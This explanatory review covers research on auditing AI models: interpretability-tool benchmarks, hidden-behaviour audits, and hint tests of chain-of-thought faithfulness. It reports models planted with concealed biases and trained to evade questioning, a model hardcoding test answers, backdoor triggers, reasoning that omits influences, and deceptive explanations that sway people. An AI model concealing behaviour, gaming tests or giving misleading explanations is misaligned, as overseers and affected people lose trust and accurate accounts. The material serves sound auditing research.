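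The rules are decision trees, which reach a yes or no by checking one to four of the ten fields. In one scenario the model decides whether to buy a car, given its brand, colour, price and so on. In the others it picks films or judges whether a request breaks a policy. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2, each with its own rule. There were 20 copies for each combination of the three scenarios, four tree sizes and three kinds of self-explanation.

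A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to answer only yes or no. The rest learned to give the right answer with a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no field with the real one. For example, a model that rejects a car because of its price might give its colour as the reason.

The test is the same for all. An agent sees ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions and, in most cases, one tool's output for those inputs. One language model, GPT-5.1, writes down the rule the decisions seem to follow, and another, GPT-4.1, uses that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 inputs the agent has not seen. The score is the percentage it predicts correctly.

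| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No self-explanation | True self-explanation | False self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's self-explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

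Prompting the model for its reason beat every tool when the self-explanations were true, but left the agent slightly worse off than having no explanation when they were false. An auditor who doesn't already know whether a model explains itself truthfully can't tell from the explanation.

Gradients and relevance patching helped by about 3 to 5 points when the self-explanations were missing or false. Gradients do for text what Saliency does for images, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The logit lens translates a network's intermediate activity into the words it would produce if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder splits that activity into thousands of labelled features, and circuit tracing maps the paths between input and output.

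*Pando* investigated why, using 80 of the car-buying models. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for over half of the variation in its relevance-patching score, but only about 2% in its logit-lens score. The logit-lens score depended mostly on which field it was, so it could show that the model was processing the car's colour but gave little indication of whether colour affected the model's decision.

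Even the best methods did little better than guessing when the rule had four fields. Most agents got around 95% of decisions right with one field, but every method fell to between 57% and 61% with four, and most credit models are far more complex than that. The researchers also gave a coding agent about 25 hours to improve on these methods, and after 78 experiments it had gained one or two points over relevance patching.

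### How much a tool can add

*Pando* also proves a limit on how much any tool could help. Suppose a guesser predicts a new decision by making the best possible use of the ten decisions and whatever explanation the model gave. If a tool's output adds I nats of information about the new decision beyond what the guesser already has (a nat is about 1.44 bits), it can raise the guesser's accuracy by at most √(I/2). For example, a tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

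The proof starts without the tool, when the guesser thinks the answer is yes with probability p and picks the likelier answer. The tool's output changes p, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits the size of the change by the information the output provides, and averaging over all cases gives an upper bound of √(I/2) on the gain in accuracy.

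A tool can get close to this limit. Suppose the guesser starts with a 50% probability of yes, and the tool moves this to 60% or 40%, equally often. The guesser's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, and the tool provides 0.0201 nats of information. But information doesn't always improve accuracy. If the guesser starts at 90% and the tool moves this to 95% or 85%, the guess is yes either way, so accuracy stays the same.

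When a model's explanation already reveals the rule, I is close to zero and we can't measure how much any tool helps. A benchmark made of such models would therefore be almost useless for evaluating tools.

The reverse inference is riskier because the limit applies to a perfect guesser, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. A tool can improve an imperfect guesser's score by drawing attention to something already in the ten decisions. There is a hint of this in one of *Pando*'s comparisons. A simple program that knows the rules are trees, and takes a vote among all the trees consistent with the ten decisions, scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three columns of the table without looking inside the model. On models with false self-explanations, it scored about the same as relevance patching.

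So part of the 3 to 5 points may come from better use of the ten decisions. But relevance patching does seem to help identify which fields matter. On a score that rewards naming the right fields and penalises naming wrong ones, it reached 78.4 for models without self-explanations, compared with 68.0 for the voting program and 61.6 for the agent with no tool.

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) reached a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders with a different test in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. When a method picks out part of a network's activity as representing a certain quantity in a task, the tester changes that part and checks whether the network's answer changes as it should. Across four tasks and five models, features from sparse autoencoders did no better on this test than the network's raw neurons. A method that learns from labelled examples of the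 quantity did best.

The benchmark's other half compares methods for finding the components that matter most for a task. Later that year, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported clear improvements in both halves from teams competing on the benchmark, and credited the gains in finding components to combinations of several methods. These results suggest that a common test can help a field make progress. This kind of benchmark needs someone with white-box access who already knows which quantity to look for, so it suits a laboratory better than an auditor facing an unfamiliar model.

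### Looking for hidden behaviour in 56 models

An auditor usually doesn't have a list of ten fields. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made the search more open in *AuditBench* (February 2026). They planted 14 behaviours in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

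Each behaviour comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrate it and half from invented documents that describe it. Many then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop, either by showing them suitable evasive replies or by doing that and also penalising revealing ones.

The auditor is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the target, sometimes using an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counts as a success if a judging model finds the right answer among the ten. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

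With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them in bulk and gave the agent the results, without looking inside the target model. The best of these had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and success rose to 58.0%. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed the false leads.

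These averages hide large differences between the four versions. The average success rate over all tools was 51.3% for models trained with documents and evasive replies, but 22.2% for those trained with chats and penalties. On the second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its result by more than 2.1 points. A company advertising a tool for reading a model's internal activity could truthfully report a gain by testing it only on the first group.

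Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can find the right evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One planted model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent quite a strong clue, features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The gap may narrow as agents improve, since the agent here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model. The same tool did help in another case, raising the detection of a model's bias against AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight, although two other kinds of tool reached 14 and 15.

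A weakness of the success rate is that nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without affecting it. Anyone acting on the findings, such as a regulator, would still have to work out which guess was correct.

### Explanations as a sign of tampering

Liu and Zou did count false alarms in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (August 2026). They studied language models that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and give a short reason each time. Someone has tampered with the model in training so that a hidden trigger in the text forces a particular answer. The auditor doesn't know the trigger and can't see inside the model, but has 256 ordinary texts to learn what normal reasons look like.

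The check only measures how much of the reason's wording comes from the text. When a tampered model calls a hostile review positive, the review doesn't support that answer, so the model's reason tends to stray from what the review says. Liu and Zou tried this on two models, five datasets and four kinds of trigger. In 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2% of the triggered texts produced the forced answer and escaped the check, which never flagged more than 3.7% of ordinary texts. Competing detectors missed most of the attacks in most cases. The worst result was for one kind of trigger in news articles, where about half of the triggered texts escaped the check on one model but only 1% did on the other.

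These models had learned to give the wrong label without any training on how to justify it. When Liu and Zou also trained them to give reasons that looked well supported, the simple check missed most attacks. A more elaborate version, which tests whether the quoted evidence alone leads the model to the same answer, caught somewhat more. Even when the auditor accepted false alarms on 20% of ordinary texts, close to half of the attacks went undetected.

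Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". They have strong evidence on whether a reason comes from the text, partial evidence on whether it supports the answer, and none on whether it caused the answer. The debt-ratio explanation that Claude gave in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test would probably meet the first two criteria, whether or not the debt ratio caused Claude's answer. A flag from a check like this is a reason to investigate, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that an explanation is honest.

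### One behaviour, many ways to plant it

The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% in *AuditBench* could have a simple cause. Perhaps some training methods plant a behaviour more strongly, and stronger behaviour is easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this in July by holding the strength constant. ("Model organism" is the field's term for a model with a planted behaviour, by analogy with laboratory mice.)

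Researchers planted three harmless habits in two small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until, with few exceptions, the habit appeared about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits with four tools that examine the model's internals. The results still varied widely with the training method, and the method that made one habit easiest to detect often did not do the same for another. Changing the base model or the source of the training data also changed the results. Shuffling the order of the data had little effect, so chance in the training is unlikely to explain the differences.

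Most test models learn their behaviour in a short extra round of training at the end. In one of the seven methods, the researchers instead built the behaviour into the model's usual preference training, where it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This is closer to how a real model might pick up a behaviour, and it usually produced some of the models that were hardest to interpret.

The largest drop came from distillation, in which a new model of a different make learns the habit from the original model's outputs. One of the four tools, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It led to the habit being correctly identified in 41.1% of cases for the original models and 16.3% for the distilled copies. For distilled copies of models that had learned the habit through preference training, the figure was 5.6%. The distilled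 copies showed the habit about as often as the originals.

Most of these results also depended on comparing the trained model with an earlier version that had not yet learned the habit. An outside auditor of a commercial model will rarely have that earlier version.

### What a fair test needs

The first requirement is a baseline without the tool. Without one, *AuditBench*'s honesty tool would be credited with a 22.3% success rate, even though it made success less likely. *Pando* shows that the baseline also has to include simply asking the model the same number of questions. It should probably include a good statistical program too.

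The second is a set of models that the tool's developers have not practised on. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models, covering six of the behaviours, for developing tools. All 12 were trained on evasive replies rather than with penalties. Averaged together, the tools that look inside the model helped on some of the models trained on evasive replies and did harm on those trained with penalties. The penalised models may be harder, but a tool could also easily fail on one kind of model because it was tuned on another. The published success counts also include behaviours from the development set, so they may somewhat overstate the tools' success. Now that all 56 models are public, anybody can practise on them, so a regulator would need new ones kept by someone other than the developers.

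Third, the test models should come from several training methods. Szablewski and colleagues recommend adding distilled models, which are cheap to make and difficult test cases. They also want benchmarks to report how often each model shows its behaviour and to match that rate across the models they compare. Otherwise a tool may look good because the behaviour was obvious.

The fourth is to score an explanation by how well someone can use it to predict the model's behaviour. *AuditBench* uses a judging model to check whether a description matches the planted behaviour, and people can disagree about how close a match has to be. Predictions avoid that problem because each one is either right or wrong, but they help only if a true explanation and a false one would lead to different predictions on the test cases. To expose the false formula for Alice's lender, for instance, the tester would have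 to include men.

Besides recording false alarms, a benchmark could include clean models, which have no planted behaviour. A regulator can rely on a search for planted behaviour only if the search has also been tested on clean models.

### Whether planted behaviour is realistic

Most of the behaviour that worries regulators arises without anyone planting it. A lender's model may pick up a bias from many thousands of past decisions, at no single step of its training and mixed with everything else it learned. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than a model like this, since a short round of training on one subject changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. A method's success on planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on behaviour that arose naturally.

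*Pando* argues that a tool's failure is still informative, because a tool that can't find a rule with two or three fields in a small model is unlikely to cope with a real audit. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that models with planted rules are easier than real ones in every respect, and they may not be.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of *Pando*'s models in October and found them damaged. The models scored 85.7% for chat quality and 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning, where 100% means as good as the original Gemma 2 or indistinguishable from it. Wang and colleagues then retrained them on the same rules by preference training, which repaired much of the damage. The more a model's general knowledge and chat improved, the more the logit lens tended to improve at recovering its rule. *Pando*'s poor result for the logit lens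 may therefore partly reflect the damage to its models. The link is only a correlation, and they report it for one of the nine tools they ran.

It is hard to know whether to raise or lower a benchmark score to correct for planted models' lack of realism. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better the closer a model had stayed to its original abilities. But Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training usually made a planted habit harder to read. Both findings can be true, because the first is about how normal the finished model is and the second is about how normal its training was.

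Wang and colleagues also planted biases closer to those a medical model might absorb in practice. Their models lean towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, towards aggressive treatment for the young, and towards low doses for Asian patients. Across 163 such models, the tools detected more of the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that the condition of a test model predicts how visible its bias will be, but nobody could use this for prediction yet because the relationship runs in opposite directions for different biases.

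A more consistent result was that an auditor without access to a model's internals was better at finding the bias the more often the model, when reasoning aloud, cited the patient's sex, age or race as a reason for its answer. Some models did this and others didn't, as the training had covered only their answers, not their reasoning. The elicitation confounder therefore also appears in models whose self-explanations nobody had designed.

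For a regulator, these benchmarks are most useful for screening out unreliable methods. A method that fails on many models with planted behaviour, built in many different ways, needs other evidence before it can be trusted. Passing shows only that a method can find what researchers planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviour carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

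## Tests of explanations on behaviour that nobody planted

When nobody has planted a rule in a model, there is no list of correct reasons to check an explanation against. But an explanation usually implies something about how the model would treat a different input, and anyone who can run the model can test that. Suppose Alice's lender says that it refused her because of a modest income and a short work history. A reader who believed this would expect the model to refuse a man with the same income and history. If the model approves him, the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction.

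Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's decisions on related inputs. Observers can often guess these decisions without any explanation, so Mayne and colleagues count only the improvement. If an observer predicts a share A of decisions correctly without the explanation and a share B with it, the score is (B − A) / (1 − A). An observer who improves from 80% to 86% gains 6 of the 20 available percentage points, a score of 30%. The scores of 11% to 37% in their study correspond to raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

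The result depends on which changes the tester tries. Changes that are too far from the original case test something other than the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues illustrate with an example from earlier work. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. This explanation doesn't help anyone predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because it contains nothing about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues therefore used pairs of real records, such as those of two patients, that differed in at most two facts.

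### How CHIVE finds a cause

Records with a few named fields are easy to vary. It is much harder to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and work out which words caused it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this search with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which they presented in *Would this change your answer?* in August 2026. It has four steps:

1. Sample. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
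2. Screen. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Investigate. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects a new batch of responses, and a separate model counts how many show the behaviour.
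4. Verify. A judge reads the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

In the main runs, the judge was the same model as the investigator, so its approval isn't strong evidence that an explanation is right. The researchers use only the measured effects of the edits anyway, and don't treat the explanations as correct answers.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script. The script had a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

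When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, although the arithmetic was identical. With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake in about 57% of responses. Showing the function without the rest of the script made little difference, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. The error rate was still 73% when a comment stated what the two parameters did. The agent concluded that names suggesting limits had misled the model, and the experiments support that well.

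Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims for a test. Every claim has the same form, that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The researchers dropped claims that fell in between. This wide gap guards against mislabelling claims by chance. When a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard deviation of about 13 points even without an edit, so chance could easily produce a 15-point change but almost certainly not a 50-point one.

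An investigation for the test data cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, and a leaner version for the training data cost about $0.90. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study, but they suggest that a regulator could afford such investigations.

### Three tools that added nothing

The researchers used the claims to test tools that read a model's internal activity. A second language model, the predictor, received the conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also query a tool up to five times. The tools were the activation oracle and the sparse autoencoder, both described in the previous section, and the natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of the model's activity at a chosen word. The researchers picked these three because they had helped auditors find planted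 behaviour, although sparse autoencoders had given no reliable benefit in *Pando*.

The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
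|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, for different numbers of queries, and after another AI model searched overnight for better ways to use the tools. It also held when the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out as vague, muddled or hard to reproduce.

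The predictors paid attention to the tools, but the tools misled them about as often as they helped. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated function. The natural-language autoencoder described the model as thinking of famous streamers, so the predictor expected that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it stopped the behaviour completely.

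The tools' output usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judging model found an explicit statement of that link in only 3 of 479 true claims. This may also be why such tools do better on planted behaviour. A planted habit tends to show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often a word in the conversation itself.

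The researchers accept the objection that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit they could run. Developers mostly want the tools for questions that no edit can clearly settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. Sophisticated behaviour of that kind might also leave clearer traces than a coding mistake. The predictors could read the model's activity but not alter it, and nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would have scored.

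Still, a tool that fails on cases people can check is hard to trust on the rest. Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The blog version of *Would this change your answer?*, written mostly by Anthropic researchers, recommends treating causal claims from such tools only as "suggestive evidence". It adds that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with simply reading the transcript, so it is unclear how much the tool contributed. The finding is more credible because it is awkward for the company that published it.

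### Whether a model mentions the hint

Self-explanations seem to offer what the tools lacked, because they often state a cause directly. Many current models also write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before answering. Testers usually check this reasoning by planting a hint in the question, rather than a habit in the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the testers check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

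In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. More recent results are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

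A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised, though the answers' shorter length could explain part of the gap. Either way, the gap matters to applicants like Alice, who would probably receive only the answer.

These percentages depend heavily on the grader. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young had three automatic graders mark the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The first searched for telltale phrases, the second did the same search but passed the cases it missed to a panel of three language models, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the percentage of cases each grader marked as faithful.

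| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The panel ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth, while Claude ranked them seventh and third. The graders were looking for slightly different things. If a model writes that a professor suggested B and then argues for B on other grounds, it has mentioned the hint but has not given it as a reason. When the hint was someone's opinion, the panel marked 97.3% of cases as faithful and Claude marked 53.9%. Young doesn't claim that any of the graders is right, and recommends that researchers report the range across several graders and publish the full instructions for each.

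Another weakness is that a model can change its answer by chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single run shouldn't count as definitive evidence about a self-explanation, because the same model can give a different answer and a different explanation the next time. Young's 41,832 runs amount to exactly one per model, question and version of the prompt. The settings minimised randomness, but some of the changed answers that Young attributed to hints may still have happened by chance.

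### Influences that arrive by another route

A hint in the question is also easier to notice than much of what influences a model in practice. An AI agent reads emails, files and search results, any of which may reveal what the user would like to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 recent models with cues of this kind. In one scenario, the question was about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's politics appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

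The researchers measured how often the reasoning behind answers that followed the user's leaning stated the decision to follow it. Every model stated this less often when the information came from a tool, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The rate was also lower for every model when the leaning had to be inferred from raw material. A second grading model gave higher rates throughout, but both patterns held.

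Asking the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it had shaped the answer was not a reliable remedy. In seven models, it narrowed the gap between tools and messages in how often they followed the user's leaning without saying so, but in four others it widened the gap. In four of the seven, the gap shrank mainly because the models had become less open about information in the user's message. A provider could therefore truthfully report a smaller gap even if its model had become less transparent overall.

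Mayne and colleagues raise the more basic objection that better models are swayed by hints less often, so hint tests will eventually run out of cases. That may be true of crude hints on exam questions. But the user's leaning still influenced answers in the study by Gema and colleagues, where between 43% and 58% of answers followed it, depending on how the model received the information.

### When self-explanations help an observer

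Hint tests check for one omission and give no credit for whatever else an explanation gets right, so Mayne and colleagues instead measured how well explanations help an observer predict a model's answers. A model's own explanations were better than those written by models from other families by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the shortfall from a perfect score. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, but its answers varied between runs, so even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%.

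Scores varied widely by task, from 42.8% for a diabetes dataset to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

For predictions of a person's income, though, explanations misled more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the problem was mostly the models' difficulty describing how they used the facts most relevant to the task, not attempts to hide social bias. That is reassuring about these datasets, but Arcuschin and colleagues found with loan applications that a model's explanation can also omit a protected trait that changed the decision.

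*Would this change your answer?* is much less encouraging about explanations of odd behaviour in conversations. The researchers asked two models why they had behaved as they did, but the replies didn't help any of five observers, who varied in ability, to predict the effects of edits. Written reasoning can miss the cause as well. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

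The researchers suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different tasks. A decision based on ten or so named facts gives the model a short list of possible reasons, one of which is likely to be relevant, while an open-ended conversation has no such list. A loan application is closer to the first kind of task, so the positive result is probably the better guide to lending, at least where the model sees a form rather than correspondence.

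### Training for better explanations

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains a model to write reasoning that lets an observer predict its answers. The model answers two versions of a question, for example with and without a hint. An observer model reads its reasoning on one version and predicts its answer to the other. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the influence, and training then favours the new reasoning over the old. The aim is to have the model disclose the influence of hints, not to stop it from following them. In one example, the trained model reasons that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, notes that the user disagrees, and says it will go along with the user.

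For hints, the score was √(d × c), where d is the share of influenced answers that the observer detects and c is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A model therefore can't score well by attributing every answer to a hint. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the observer detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

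In a more general setting, the second version was a related question, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training improved the observer's accuracy there by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, an observer who saw no reasoning improved too, so the model had become more predictable without explaining itself better. The 35 and the 2 are not on the same scale, and Hase and Potts had deliberately chosen related questions on which the model's behaviour would surprise the observer. But other results also suggest that the improvement was narrow. Training on one setting didn't carry over to the other, and it raised the score for hints *against* an answer only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of one.

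A provider could therefore train a model to do very well on a published hint test while its explanations barely improved elsewhere.

CHIVE's developers tried more varied training material. They showed a model one of its own responses, asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour, and trained it on the measured result. Two models, each trained on more than 36,000 such questions, got better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations. They also improved on questions about hints, which the training had not included. One test used moral disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it wasn't. The larger model still rarely said so, at 11% and 0%.

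Neither model did clearly better than Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the same transcripts. A different model trained on the same data also predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. The trained models had apparently learned how a particular model tends to behave, without gaining insight into their own workings. This finding is hard to reconcile with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations, and other studies of the question also disagree. The finding may be good news for auditors, because it suggests that an outsider who can run a model often enough could train an independent predictor instead of relying on the model's own account.

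Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones worse at predicting, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Grading predictions instead of stories

The evidence is much stronger for a common test of what an explanation predicts than for a common test of how it reads. A regulator could let a provider submit the explanation in any form, such as an attribution, a counterfactual or a paragraph of text. After receiving it, an outsider would choose a set of edits, have observers predict the results with and without the explanation, and run each edit many times. This would supply most of what ISO/IEC's definition of behavioural accuracy lacks.

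The standard would have to specify the observers, or require several, because the same explanations can help a weak observer and mislead a strong one. It would also have to include kinds of edit that the provider hadn't trained for, including some that remove a reason for the decision and some that change facts the explanation leaves out.

Such a score would describe a method's average performance without identifying the 5% to 15% of explanations that misled every observer. If Alice disputed the refusal of her application, it would make more sense to rerun it with the gender changed than to look up how well the lender's explanations usually perform.

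Prediction tests don't fully avoid the grading problem, since CHIVE needs a language model to judge whether a response shows the behaviour. But a loan model's output is either an approval or a refusal, so two auditors who run the same edits enough times should get nearly the same count.

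## Studies of how people judge and use explanations

Most of the prediction tests described so far used language models as readers, but Alice and anyone at a regulator who reads her lender's letter are people. The simplest test of an explanation would be to ask people whether it is good, which works only if they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

### Talked into a slower route

In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes between two points, each marked with its travel time. Participants first chose a route on their own. Then an AI agent recommended one, usually a longer one, and they chose again. The researchers had in mind a shop owner who pays for an AI model that sends drivers past the shop.

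The researchers had four agents argue for their routes in different styles, based on findings about how people respond to explanations, but none of the agents gave a real reason for its choice.

| Agent | What its text contained | Share of attempts that changed the choice | Participants who would install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Long, true generalities about distance, terrain and traffic signals | Over 43% | 40% |
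| Contrastive | A comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the driver's "discerning taste" | 18% | 4% |

44 of the 50 participants (88%) changed their route at least once. This figure is less striking than it sounds, because it counts anyone who switched on any of several attempts. At the success rates in the table, about three in four people would switch at least once even if each agent had only one try.

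In guidelines based on these results, Masters and colleagues recommend that designers present only relevant information and help users make their own comparisons instead of choosing one for them. They also recommend that designers keep human-like features to a minimum, remind users that AI systems are not their friends, and make the full data behind a decision available on demand.

A fifth agent followed these guidelines but still recommended a route that served its own interests. It gave no written explanation, listed the routes by speed in a table, and changed people's choices only 10.7% of the time. The study can't separate the effect of removing the persuasive text from the effect of the table, which made a slow route easier to spot. The study also had no group that received a truthful and relevant explanation.

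The table's last column matters most to anyone who wants to use human judgement as a test. When Masters and colleagues asked people which agent they would like in their own car, 78% chose one of the two that had most often persuaded people to switch.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

In an earlier experiment, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022, *Deceptive AI Explanations*) used an AI model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words supporting each classification. They secretly reversed some of the classifications and highlighted the words that best supported the reversed ones. They showed 25 cases to each of 200 people recruited online and asked how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the classification was correct.

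The researchers excluded people who had rushed or given the same answer every time, which left 3,500 answers from 140 participants. Average agreement was 3.74 for the honest cases and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008) but very small. No participants saw the verdicts without highlights, so some of the agreement may have come from inattention or trust in the verdict itself.

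Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. They asked 589 people to rate the truth of 20 news headlines from 1 to 5, before and after feedback from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants got only a verdict of true or false, while the others also got an explanation.

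The 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* reports that a wrong verdict alone made people believe false headlines more, and that adding an explanation raised belief by another 0.32 points. For true headlines, adding an explanation to a wrong verdict lowered belief by a further 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did.

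People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. At least for false headlines, explanations were less convincing when they didn't logically support the verdict.

These explanations argued for a claim about the world and did not describe how the model had reached its verdict. The researchers had also filtered them for quality. The study is therefore evidence about how much reasons can persuade people, but only indirect evidence about explanations of how a model works.

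### Asking for an opinion or setting a task

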